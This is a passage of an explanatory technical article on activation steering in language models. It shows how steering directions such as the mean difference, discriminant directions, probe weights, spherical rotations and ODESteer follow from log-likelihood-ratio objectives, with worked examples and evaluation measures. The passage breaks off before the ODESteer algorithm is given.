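# Log-likelihood-ratio objectives for steering language model activations along learned concept directions

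## What does it mean to steer a model along a concept direction?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs by altering its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and reply. It leaves the user's prompt and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged. The alteration usually consists of adding a list of numbers to the activations, and the hard part is choosing that list. One family of methods chooses it by raising a log-likelihood ratio, a statistical score that compares how probable an observation is under two rival hypotheses.

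### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, roughly thirty in a model with seven or eight billion weights. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written $h$. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

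Because layers add to the stream, a change made halfway up stays in the sum. Steering exploits this. At a chosen layer it replaces the activation by

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the concept direction, $\alpha$ is the steering strength and the product $\alpha v$ is the steering vector. The remaining layers then run as usual on $h'$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect on the output scores into two parts: the added vector, which persists to the output through the residual connections, and everything else that the addition changes. There is also a choice of where in the text to add it. As *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) points out, changing the prompt's activations already affects later tokens, which attend to them, while continued steering also changes each newly generated position directly.

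Adding a vector to a language model's activations partway through its computation can change the output in a meaningful way instead of just adding noise. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that many high-level properties of text correspond roughly to straight directions in activation space. Part of the evidence for it is that such additions work at all. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* introduced a simple version called Activation Addition. In one example, the model is run on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", and its activations at one layer are recorded. The "Hate" activations are subtracted from the "Love" activations, and the difference is multiplied by a coefficient and added while the model processes another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".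 The method needs no training, only a pair of prompts and some trial and error over the layer and the coefficient.

### Where the direction comes from

One pair defines a concept poorly, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Most methods therefore use two larger sets of contrastive examples, a desired set that shows the concept and an undesired set that lacks it, to try to average out unrelated differences.

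Truthfulness is the example here. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, designed so that a person with a common misconception would get them wrong. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Each question comes with true and false reference answers, so the set can supply contrasting examples as well as test models. In *ODESTEER*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) expanded the questions into 5,918 pairs, each a question with a true or false answer. They ran each pair through the model and kept the activation at the last token. This gives two sets of points in activation space, one from truthful answers and one from untruthful answers.

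The labels guarantee that the answers differ in truth, but here the answers also differ in style. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In response, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* recommends a new version with two answers per question, partly because extra options invite odd-one-out guessing. Yet *Judging by the Cover* still separates true from false answers in the two-answer version, again without the question, using six surface cues such as length, hedging and the number of negations. These audits examined texts rather than activations, but a direction learned from such answers may partly capture how careful an answer sounds.

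### The log-likelihood ratio

Suppose someone hands over an activation $h$ and asks which cloud it came from. A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given hypothesis is true. Activations vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero, and a density (probability per unit of volume) takes the place of a probability. Write $p_+$ for the density of truthful activations and $p_-$ for that of untruthful ones. The log-likelihood ratio, or log-density ratio in this continuous case, is

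$$r(h) = \log p_+(h) - \log p_-(h).$$

It is positive where $h$ is more typical of truthful answers and negative where it is more typical of untruthful ones.

Bayes' rule connects this score to the probability that one actually wants. The probability of "truthful" given $h$ is $p_+(h)$ times the prior probability of "truthful", divided by the overall density of $h$. The same holds for "untruthful" with $p_-$. Dividing one expression by the other cancels the overall density, and taking logarithms gives

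$$\log\frac{P(\text{truthful}\mid h)}{P(\text{untruthful}\mid h)} = r(h) + \log\frac{P(\text{truthful})}{P(\text{untruthful})}.$$

The posterior log-odds equal the log-likelihood ratio plus the prior log-odds. In a made-up example, a model answers truthfully a quarter of the time, so the prior odds are 1 to 3 and their natural logarithm is −1.10. One activation has density 0.36 among truthful examples and 0.12 among untruthful ones, which gives a ratio of 3, with logarithm 1.10. The two logarithms sum to zero, so the posterior odds are even. At another activation, where the densities are 0.36 and 0.04, the log-ratio is 2.20, so the posterior log-odds are 1.10 and the probability of "truthful" is 75%.

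The ratio is also arguably the best possible score to compute from $h$ for this job. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if each hypothesis fully specifies the distribution of the data (a "simple" hypothesis), no test with the same false-alarm rate detects more true cases than one that sets a threshold on the likelihood ratio.

### From reading the score to raising it

A detector computes $r(h)$ and stops. Steering uses the same function as an objective: it moves $h$ so that $r(h)$ goes up. The gradient of a function, written $\nabla_h r(h)$, collects its rates of change along every coordinate into one vector, and that vector points in the direction in which the function rises fastest per unit of distance. Zhao and colleagues take it as the steering direction,

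$$v(h) = \nabla_h \left[\log p_+(h) - \log p_-(h)\right],$$

and read ordinary activation addition as a single step along it. The prior log-odds do not depend on $h$, so they drop out of the gradient; raising the ratio and raising the posterior probability of "truthful" call for the same move. Depending on how one models the two densities, the direction is either the same for every activation or different from point to point. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, go as far as to claim that many existing steering methods optimise this objective implicitly, without a principled derivation.

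Neyman and Pearson's theorem does not cover steered activations, because it concerns activations drawn from one of the two populations and a steered activation was drawn from neither. In the numerical example, moving $h$ from the first point to the second raises the computed probability of a truthful answer from 50% to 75%, but whether the reply becomes more truthful depends on what the later layers do with $h'$, which can only be determined by experiment. A high ratio also does not guarantee that the activation is a normal one. Densities of 0.0009 and 0.0001 give the same 9 to 1 ratio as 0.36 and 0.04, but at a point where the model has hardly any examples of either kind. Such a point lies near the edge of the data's support, the region that the examples cover, where estimates of the ratio are least reliable.

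### A ratio over activations or a ratio over texts

So far the observation has been an activation. One can instead ask how probable the steered model makes a desired text compared with an undesired one. A language model builds a text token by token, so its log-likelihood for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given what precedes it. With a steering vector $v$ in place, the ratio over texts is

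$$\log p_v(y_+ \mid x) - \log p_v(y_- \mid x),$$

where $y_+$ is, say, the answer that dinosaurs died out long before humans appeared and $y_-$ the answer that the two lived side by side. If the unsteered model gives these answers log-likelihoods of −12 and −9, the ratio is −3. If steering changes them to −10 and −11, the ratio is +1, and the true answer is now about 2.7 times as probable as the false one.

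Strictly speaking this compares two observations under one model, where the textbook ratio compares one observation under two hypotheses. The textbook form returns once the unsteered model, $p_0$, serves as a reference:

$$\log\frac{p_v(y_+ \mid x)}{p_0(y_+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_v(y_- \mid x)}{p_0(y_- \mid x)}.$$

Each fraction is now a likelihood ratio between the steered and the unsteered model for the same text. In the dinosaur example, the first term is +2 and the second is −2, so the difference is 4. Subtracting the reference does not change the gradient of this difference for a single pair, because $p_0$ does not depend on $v$. The subtraction does affect training when the method passes the difference through a nonlinear loss function, which weights each pair according to how far steering has already shifted it.

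The two ratios need different data and different amounts of computation. The ratio over activations needs only labelled examples, and the desired and undesired examples don't have to be paired. For example, Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 toxic and 5,000 benign comments to reduce toxicity. Each example requires one forward pass, and fitting a simple statistical model to the recorded activations takes little computation. But $p_+$ and $p_-$ are unknown, so a method has to estimate their ratio in thousands of dimensions from a few thousand points, which requires simplifying assumptions. The estimate also doesn't use the layers above the chosen one.

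The ratio over texts needs desired and undesired continuations, normally of the same prompt. The model computes their probabilities exactly, so no density needs estimating. But learning $v$ requires backpropagating gradients from the output through every layer above the intervention, for many examples and many updates. The objective therefore directly includes the later layers' effect on the vector. It still doesn't measure freely generated answers, since the likelihoods are of texts that somebody else wrote. It also complicates evaluation, because Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice task scores a model by the share of likelihood it gives to the true reference answers, which is very close to what a vector trained on such likelihoods is optimized for.

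Gradient-based control of a model's hidden state predates both lines of work. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a small attribute classifier to GPT-2. Before each new token, they took three to ten gradient steps that changed the stored attention vectors of earlier tokens to raise the log-probability of the attribute. They warned that these steps alone soon produce unrealistic text, so they added terms that kept the output close to the original model's.

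### What a test of steering has to report

Given that warning, a single score is never enough to evaluate steering. Researchers have to report whether the concept appears in the output, whether the text stays fluent, and what else changed.

A concept such as truthfulness can be hard to score. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replies "No comment" to everything is perfectly truthful. They therefore scored informativeness as well. Their best model in 2021 gave true answers 58% of the time but answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 94% and 87% for a human. To avoid rewarding uninformative answers, steering papers often report the product of the truthfulness and informativeness rates. Comparisons across years are only approximate because the original GPT-3 judges are no longer available,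 and Zhao and colleagues used fine-tuned Llama 2 models instead.

The standard measure of fluency is perplexity. A separate language model reads the generated text, and perplexity is the exponential of its average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 15 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 15 equally likely tokens. Dalili and colleagues give a case where reporting toxicity without perplexity would mislead badly. On the model Falcon-7B, adding a fixed mean difference cut the toxicity score from 0.255 to 0.076, the lowest of any method they tried, but raised perplexity from about 15 to about 76. Much of that text was probably no longer good prose. Low perplexity doesn't guarantee good prose, because repetitive text is also easy to predict,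 so both groups also count how many of the word sequences in the output are distinct.

For side effects, one general measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities $P$ of the steered model and $Q$ of the unsteered one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The average log-likelihood ratio between the steered and original models, taken over tokens the steered model picks, is zero when the two agree exactly. A large value on prompts unrelated to the concept means that the steering vector does more than intended. The ratio does not distinguish a harmless change of wording from a lost ability, so abilities need separate tests. *RealControlBench* (2026) states the aim as raising a readout of the chosen behaviour while leaving accuracy, fluency and instruction following unchanged. The choice of test matters a good deal. *Steering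 Language Models With Activation Engineering* found a negligible effect on unrelated factual questions, but did not examine reasoning. Dalili and colleagues fitted steering methods on TruthfulQA, then tested the steered models on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Several of the earlier methods had made the models more truthful but substantially less accurate.

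## Which steering directions follow from a likelihood ratio between activations?

Computing the gradient of $\log p_+(h) - \log p_-(h)$ requires assumptions about the two densities. Simple assumptions give short formulas, several of which are steering vectors that researchers were already using for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues showed this for the two most common methods, and Dalili and colleagues extended it to methods that rotate activations instead of adding to them. The cases in between come from classical statistics.

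### Identity covariance gives the mean difference

The simplest assumption is that the desired and undesired activations form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds that differ only in where they are centred. A covariance matrix describes the shape of such a cloud, recording how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the covariance is the identity matrix $I$, the cloud is round, with variance 1 in every direction. For $d$ coordinates and means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, the log-densities are

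$$\log p_\pm(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h-\mu_\pm\rVert^2 - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last term does not depend on $h$, so its gradient is zero. The gradient of the squared-distance term is $-(h-\mu_\pm)$, the vector that leads from $h$ back to the mean. Subtracting the undesired gradient from the desired one gives

$$\nabla_h r(h) = -(h-\mu_+) + (h-\mu_-) = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

Since $h$ has cancelled from the gradient, the log-likelihood ratio increases fastest along the mean difference from every starting point. Because this direction is constant, one large step reaches the same activation as many small steps of the same total length. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) replaced the single pair of prompts in Activation Addition with a set of contrasting examples and added the resulting mean difference to the residual stream.

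Changing the variance changes the gradient's length but not its direction. With covariance $\sigma^2 I$, the gradient is $(\mu_+-\mu_-)/\sigma^2$, so for a variance of 0.01 it is a hundred times as long as the mean difference. The derivation therefore explains the direction in which contrastive activation addition moves an activation, but not the size of the move.

### A shared covariance gives the discriminant direction

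Real activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Suppose that both clouds are still Gaussian and still have the same shape, but that the shape is now an arbitrary covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\log p_\pm(h) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_\pm)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_\pm) + \text{constant}.$$

Multiplying out produces the term $-\tfrac{1}{2}h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ in both log-densities, and it cancels in the difference. What remains is linear in $h$:

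$$r(h) = (\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}h - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_+^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_+ - \mu_-^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_-\right).$$

Its gradient is

$$\nabla_h r(h) = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

the discriminant direction of linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. Compared with the mean difference, it gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot within each set and more weight to directions in which they hardly vary. A gap of one unit between the means is strong evidence if activations normally stray by a tenth of a unit, and weak evidence if they normally stray by ten.

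The mean difference and its product with $\Sigma^{-1}$ point in the same direction when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) uses this to justify judging mean-difference vectors by a discriminant criterion. The directions also coincide when the gap between the means lies along a principal axis of the covariance, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ then only rescales the gap, dividing it by the variance along that axis. *Genesis Steering* (2026) proves that in this case moving along the mean difference is the shortest way to cross the boundary between the classes.

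In other cases the angle can be large. If $k$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along the principal axes, the cosine of the angle can be as low as $2\sqrt{k}/(k+1)$. A ratio of 16 allows an angle of up to about 62 degrees, and a ratio of 10,000 allows up to about 89 degrees.

Estimating $\Sigma$ is also much harder than estimating two means. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma$ has more than eight million distinct entries, and its estimate has no inverse when there are fewer examples than coordinates. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity and invert $\Sigma + \gamma I$. As $\gamma$ grows, the resulting direction moves from the discriminant direction toward the mean difference, so discriminant directions computed in practice usually lie between the two.

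### A worked example in two dimensions

Take a desired mean of $(2,1)$, an undesired mean of $(0,0)$ and a shared covariance with variance 4 along the first coordinate, variance 0.25 along the second and no correlation. The mean difference is $(2,1)$. Dividing each coordinate by its variance gives the discriminant direction, $(0.5, 4)$. The two directions are about 56 degrees apart, and the log-ratio is

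$$r(h) = 0.5\,h_1 + 4\,h_2 - 2.5.$$

We compare steps that start at the undesired mean, where the log-ratio is −2.5, and have length $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ (the distance between the means) or twice that.

| Step from (0, 0) | Lands at | Log-ratio there | Desired density, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, length 2.24 | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 100% |
| Discriminant direction, length 2.24 | (0.28, 2.22) | 6.5 | 3.5% |
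| Mean difference, length 4.47 | (4, 2) | 7.5 | 8.2% |
| Discriminant direction, length 4.47 | (0.55, 4.44) | 15.5 | about 4 in 100 billion |

For a step of the same length, the discriminant direction raises the log-ratio much more. But it does so by moving along the second coordinate, in which activations vary little, and it reaches a point that is unusual even among desired activations. The log-ratio is high there because the point is even rarer among undesired activations, whose density has fallen to about 0.005% of its peak. Doubling the step moves the activation outside both sets of examples, yet the log-ratio keeps rising. Because the log-ratio is linear, it has no maximum, so the objective doesn't determine how large the step should be.

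The comparison also depends on how the length of a step is measured. The gradient raises the log-ratio fastest per unit of ordinary distance. Distance can instead be measured in standard deviations, so that a step along a direction in which activations vary little counts as long. This standardised length of a vector $v$ is $\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, and the mean difference raises the log-ratio fastest for a given standardised length. In the example, the shorter discriminant step has a standardised length of 4.4, while the mean-difference step of equal ordinary length has a standardised length of only 2.2. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses the same Gaussian model to analyse when a language model could detect that someone has steered it. In that analysis, a steering vector with a larger standardised length is easier to detect.

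The discriminant direction compares more favorably when steps are small. Moving along it reaches the boundary, where the log-ratio is zero, after 0.62 units of ordinary distance, compared with 1.12 along the mean difference. It reaches a log-ratio of 2.5 after 1.24 units, where the desired density is still 59% of its peak. Experiments are needed to show whether a short, unusual displacement disrupts a language model less than a longer, more typical one. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best directions for reading a concept differ from the best directions for steering it.

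Dalili and colleagues address part of the support problem with a separate gate. The gate compares the prompt's activation with the stored examples and weakens or switches off the steering when the activation is unlike them. For example, this limits the effect of a vector learned on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt is an arithmetic question. But the gate is applied to the activation before steering, so it does not check whether the steered activation resembles the examples.

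### Unequal covariances make the direction depend on the activation

If the two clouds have different shapes, with covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_h r(h) = \Sigma_-^{-1}(h-\mu_-) - \Sigma_+^{-1}(h-\mu_+),$$

which changes from one activation to the next. A single coordinate is enough to show the consequences. Let both means be zero, with variance 1 among desired activations and variance 4 among undesired ones. The mean difference is zero, so contrastive activation addition has nothing to add. The gradient of the log-ratio is $h/4 - h = -0.75h$, which pulls every activation toward the centre. If the variances change places, the gradient is $+0.75h$ and pushes activations outward, harder the further out they already are.

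Pham and colleagues designed their method to address this limitation. In their theoretical model, an activation is a sum of many overlapping features, and the two sets may differ in a feature's variance as well as its mean. They apply a random nonlinear map to the activations to turn differences in variance into differences in means, which simple subtraction can detect. Their theorem guarantees an improvement only when the variance gap is large enough relative to the gap between the means.

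Some evidence suggests that a single direction is a compromise in real models too. *Curveball Steering* (2026) computed a separate displacement for each activation for one behaviour, corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction). The displacements formed distinct clusters instead of gathering around the overall mean difference. They came from the paper's own nonlinear method, though, so the clusters may partly reflect how that method works.

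### Logistic regression gives the probe weights

One can also estimate the ratio without describing either density. Logistic regression trains a probe on labelled activations. The probe computes a weighted sum $\theta^\top h + b$ and converts it into a probability $q(h)$ that $h$ belongs to the desired set, in such a way that

$$\log\frac{q(h)}{1-q(h)} = \theta^\top h + b.$$

The left-hand side estimates the posterior log-odds in the training data. If the data contain $N_+$ desired and $N_-$ undesired examples, the prior odds are $N_+/N_-$, and subtracting their logarithm leaves an estimate of the log-density ratio:

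$$r(h) \approx \theta^\top h + b + \log\frac{N_-}{N_+}, \qquad \nabla_h r(h) \approx \theta.$$

The class-size correction and $b$ drop out of the gradient because neither depends on the activation, and the same is true of any prior-odds term. TruthfulQA averages 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so the correction adds about 0.25 to every activation's score.

If the activations are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probe weights point along the discriminant direction given enough data. Logistic regression makes the weaker assumption that the log-ratio is linear, whatever the individual densities are. Because the log-ratio is still linear, what the two-dimensional example showed about scores rising outside the data also applies to probes.

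*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) trained one such probe for every attention head in LLaMA-7B. An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel within a layer, each adding its own vector to the residual stream. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, while the best classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly as true or false. The method selects the heads with the most accurate probes and adds $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to the output of each at every generated token, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along $\theta$. Using the probe weights as $\theta$ follows from the likelihood ratio, but the default version uses the mean difference instead, which did better in the paper's tests.

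Li and colleagues describe a shift along the probe weights $\theta$ as equivalent to one gradient step that raises the probability $q$ of "truthful". This is correct for the direction but not the length. The gradient of the probability is $q(1-q)\theta$, so if the probe gives an activation a 1% chance of being truthful, a literal gradient step would be about 100 times shorter than $\theta$ and would barely move the activations that most need moving. The gradient of the log-ratio has the same length for every activation, which is closer to what the method does.

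After a search over settings, they chose 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$, which moves each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations along its direction. This shift is surprisingly large given the support problem, since practically no natural activation would lie that far out under the Gaussian model. The intervention still raised truthfulness, perhaps because the shifted outputs are only a small part of what the residual stream receives. Evidently, steering can work even when it moves one component of the model outside the support.

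### Densities on a sphere give rotations

Activations at a given layer tend to have similar lengths (norms). Dalili and colleagues measured last-token activations on TruthfulQA in four models and found that the norms typically varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% around the layer's average. If length carries little information, we can divide it out and treat each activation as a direction $u = h/\lVert h\rVert$, a point on a sphere of radius 1.

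The von Mises–Fisher density is the simplest bell shape on a sphere. It has a mean direction $\mu$, itself a unit vector, and a concentration $\kappa > 0$ that determines how tightly the points gather around it:

$$p_+(u) = C(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\mu^\top u}.$$

Take this as the density of desired activations, and let undesired activations be uniform, equally likely to point anywhere. The uniform density is a constant, so $r(u) = \kappa\mu^\top u + \text{constant}$. In ordinary space the gradient would be $\kappa\mu$, but a step along $\mu$ would generally leave the sphere. Removing the part of $\kappa\mu$ that points straight outward at $u$ leaves

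$$\nabla_{\text{sphere}}\, r(u) = \kappa\left(\mu - (\mu^\top u)\,u\right).$$

This vector is tangent to the sphere at $u$ and points along the shortest arc from $u$ to $\mu$, so following it rotates the activation toward the mean direction.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, carry out this rotation in a single step. They set $\mu$ to the mean difference scaled to length 1, and compute the angle $\varphi$ between $u$ and $\mu$. They then turn the activation through a fraction $t$ of that angle and restore its original length:

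$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,u + \frac{\sin(t\varphi)}{\sin\varphi}\,\mu\right).$$

For an activation of length 10 at right angles to $\mu$, a fraction of one third turns the activation by 30 degrees and keeps its length at 10. To turn it by the same angle, addition needs a steering vector of length 5.8, which stretches the activation to 11.5.

Dalili and colleagues chose the uniform density when they fitted Spherical Steering into the likelihood-ratio account. The original description by You and colleagues instead uses two opposite poles, a truthful one at $\mu$ and a "hallucinated" one at $-\mu$, each with a score of von Mises–Fisher form. The log-ratio is then $2\kappa\mu^\top u$, and its gradient points the same way as with the uniform density but is twice as long. You and colleagues use this ratio only to set the fraction $t$. Their gate computes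 $-\tanh(\kappa\mu^\top u)$, a rescaled log-ratio. It leaves the activation alone if the result is below a threshold, and otherwise rotates it further the closer it is to the hallucinated pole. The likelihood ratio therefore controls how far the activation moves, while the direction comes from the mean difference.

The assumed density also doesn't match the data. Fitting a von Mises–Fisher density to the desired activations would put $\mu$ at their average direction, whereas Spherical Steering puts it at the direction of the difference between the desired and undesired means. Suppose the desired mean is $(10, 1)$ and the undesired mean is $(10, -1)$, so the two sets share a large common component. The mean difference then points along the second axis, about 84 degrees away from a typical desired activation. Rotating an activation all the way to $\mu$ would therefore preserve its length but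 leave it far from the desired examples.

It is less clear how much keeping the length constant matters. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, studied seven language models and found that concepts are encoded mainly in an activation's angle, although its length still affects how stable steering is. *GGSS* (2026) compared addition and rotation as ways of reducing bias in models that process images and text. In models with 4 and 7 billion weights, the difference was within sampling noise. In a 12-billion-weight model, rotation was significantly better, and addition at excessive strength raised the measured bias to about nine times its unsteered level. Adding a vector and then restoring the original length also failed in that model, with 72 of 80 replies unparseable, so keeping the length fixed is not enough to keep the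 model working.

### Reflections and sums of normalised differences

Pham and Nguyen (2024), in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, were also trying to preserve the norm. They warned that large additive steps disturb it and can in extreme cases turn the output into complete gibberish. Their method trains a probe without the constant $b$, so that its boundary passes through the origin, and reflects undesired activations across that boundary with the matrix

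$$H = I - \frac{2\,\theta\theta^\top}{\theta^\top\theta}.$$

The reflection keeps the length of $h$ and reverses the sign of its probe score, since $\theta^\top H h = -\theta^\top h$. A small neural network, trained on pairs of desired and undesired activations, predicts an angle, and the method rotates $h$ by that angle toward its reflection $Hh$. The method does not change activations that the probe already classifies as desired. Dalili and colleagues show that the rotation initially moves $h$ along the gradient of the probe's estimated log-ratio on the sphere.

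Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, apply the von Mises–Fisher density to differences between activations instead of to the activations themselves. Their method, SAND, starts from $n$ contrasting pairs, takes the difference $\delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for each and scales it to length 1. The log-likelihood of the scaled differences is

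$$\kappa\,\mu^\top\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\delta_i}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert} + n\log C(\kappa).$$

For any $\kappa$, the unit vector $\mu$ that maximises this quantity points along the sum of the normalised differences, so that sum gives the concept direction.

An ordinary mean difference weights each pair by the length of its difference, while SAND weights all pairs equally. For two differences, $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the mean difference points 18 degrees away from the first axis and SAND's direction points 45 degrees away. A second variant measures the lengths with the covariance of the model's vocabulary vectors. It is called "whitening", but it only changes the weights in the sum and never multiplies the result by an inverse within-class covariance, so it does not produce the discriminant direction. SAND also maximises a likelihood over possible directions $\mu$, given the data, whereas the other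 methods raise a likelihood ratio over activations $h$, with the densities fixed.

| Method | Assumed density or ratio | Direction, up to length |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | Gaussians with identity covariance | $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Gaussians with shared covariance $\Sigma$ | $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | Gaussians with covariances $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ | $\Sigma_-^{-1}(h-\mu_-) - \Sigma_+^{-1}(h-\mu_+)$ |
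| Inference-time intervention, probe version | Linear log-ratio from logistic regression | $\theta$ |
| Spherical Steering | Von Mises–Fisher around $\mu$ against uniform | $\mu - (\mu^\top u)\,u$ |
| Householder pseudo-rotation | Linear log-ratio on the sphere, no constant | $\theta - (\theta^\top u)\,u$ at the start, for undesired activations only |
| SAND | Von Mises–Fisher for normalised pair differences | $\sum_i \delta_i/\lVert\delta_i\rVert$ |

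### How much does the common formula explain?

The formula accounts only for directions, as Dalili and colleagues note, but much of these methods' effect depends on the step size. In Pham and Nguyen's tests on the single-answer version of TruthfulQA, Llama 2 selected the true answer 29.6% of the time unsteered and 51.8% of the time with the full method. Without the network that predicts the angle, the score was 30.1%, so the direction that the ratio accounts for improved the score very little by itself. Li and colleagues say they have no theoretical argument for their choice of steering strength.

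Most of these methods did not start from a likelihood ratio either. Contrastive activation addition grew out of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, and the two rotation methods grew out of the observation that norms are stable. Deriving the methods from a likelihood ratio afterwards can still be useful if the assumptions have consequences that researchers can check. For example, identity covariance implies that the two sets differ only along the mean difference, so a second probe restricted to perpendicular directions should do no better than chance. Li and colleagues trained such a probe, and it beat chance. They concluded that truth occupies a subspace with more than one dimension. A shared, non-isotropic covariance would also explain the result. In the two-dimensional example, a probe perpendicular to the discriminant direction still classifies about 68% of activations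 correctly, compared with 87% for the discriminant direction, even though the log-ratio depends on only one direction. Errors in estimating the first probe could also contribute.

A method's success is also weak evidence that activations follow the densities assumed in its derivation. Multiplying $p_+$ and $p_-$ by the same function of $h$ (and rescaling both by a common constant if necessary) leaves their ratio unchanged, so very different pairs of densities lead to the same direction. For example, the direction in Spherical Steering is the same whether the undesired activations are assumed to be spread uniformly or gathered around the opposite pole.

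The two accounts also make different claims. Zhao and colleagues work in ordinary flat space and treat the log-ratio as a barrier function, which in control theory is a function that is positive in the region where a system should stay. This lets them include methods that use no densities and optimise some other score, such as the output of a trained value network. But their general condition requires only that steering increase the function, and half of all directions do that when the function is linear. With a shared covariance, the mean difference always increases the log-ratio, because $(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ is positive whenever the means differ, but it is not the steepest direction in ordinary distance.

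Dalili and colleagues credit this earlier account and make the geometry an explicit choice, which lets them include Spherical Steering and Householder pseudo-rotation. In their appendix they narrow the claim about implicit optimisation to what the algebra supports, which is that one can interpret the methods' directions as gradients of the log-density ratio under specified models or fitted estimates.

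## How do methods follow a ratio that is not linear?

When the log-ratio is not linear, its gradient at the starting point is reliable only nearby. A long step in that direction can miss the desired region or even start to lower the ratio. Two methods from 2026 address this by taking a short step, recomputing the gradient and repeating. ODESteer, by Zhao and colleagues, fits one nonlinear function to the labelled activations and moves in the direction that increases it. COBRAS, by Dalili and colleagues, uses the labelled activations directly, computing an attraction to the desired ones and a repulsion from the undesired ones.

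### Activation addition as a single Euler step

Suppose that an activation moves continuously, and that a rule $v$ gives its velocity at every place it passes through:

$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = v(h(t)), \qquad h(0) = h.$$

This is an ordinary differential equation, the ODE in ODESteer. The time $t$ is fictitious. It measures how far the steering of one token's activation at one layer has progressed, while the model itself waits. Such equations rarely have a solution that one can write down, so programs approximate the path. Euler's method, the simplest way, treats the velocity as constant for a short interval, moves the activation accordingly, and looks up the velocity at the new place. With $K$ intervals and a total time $T$, each step is

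$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{K}\,v(h_k).$$

For $K = 1$ this gives $h + T\,v(h)$, which is ordinary activation addition with $T$ as the steering strength. The error of that single step grows roughly as $T^2$. If $v$ is constant, as it is for the mean difference, the step has no error, so extra steps help only when $v$ depends on the activation.

### How ODESteer fits the ratio

ODESteer models the log-density ratio as

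$$\hat r(h) = w^\top \phi(h) + b,$$

where $\phi(h)$ is a long list of features computed from the activation, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers. (Zhao and colleagues write $a$ for the activation and $h(a)$ for this function.) The formula is linear in $w$, so logistic regression can still fit it. But the features include products of two coordinates, which makes $\hat r$ curved as a function of $h$.

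An activation with 4,096 coordinates has more than eight million distinct products of this kind. ODESteer compresses them with a polynomial count sketch, which Ninh Pham and Rasmus Pagh introduced in 2013. The sketch assigns every coordinate at random to one of 8,000 buckets, with a random sign, and then does the same again independently. The product of coordinates $i$ and $j$ goes into the bucket whose number is the sum of $i$'s first bucket number and $j$'s second one, starting again from the beginning after 8,000. Each bucket adds up about two thousand products, and a fast Fourier transform computes all the sums without forming the products one by one. Since the signs are random, unrelated products tend to cancel when one compares two sketches. On average, the inner product of the sketches of $x$ and $y$ equals the polynomial kernel

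$$(\gamma\, x^\top y + c_0)^2,$$

with $\gamma = 0.1$ and $c_0 = 1$ in ODESteer. The constant $c_0$ brings in single coordinates alongside the products.

The whole algorithm is short:

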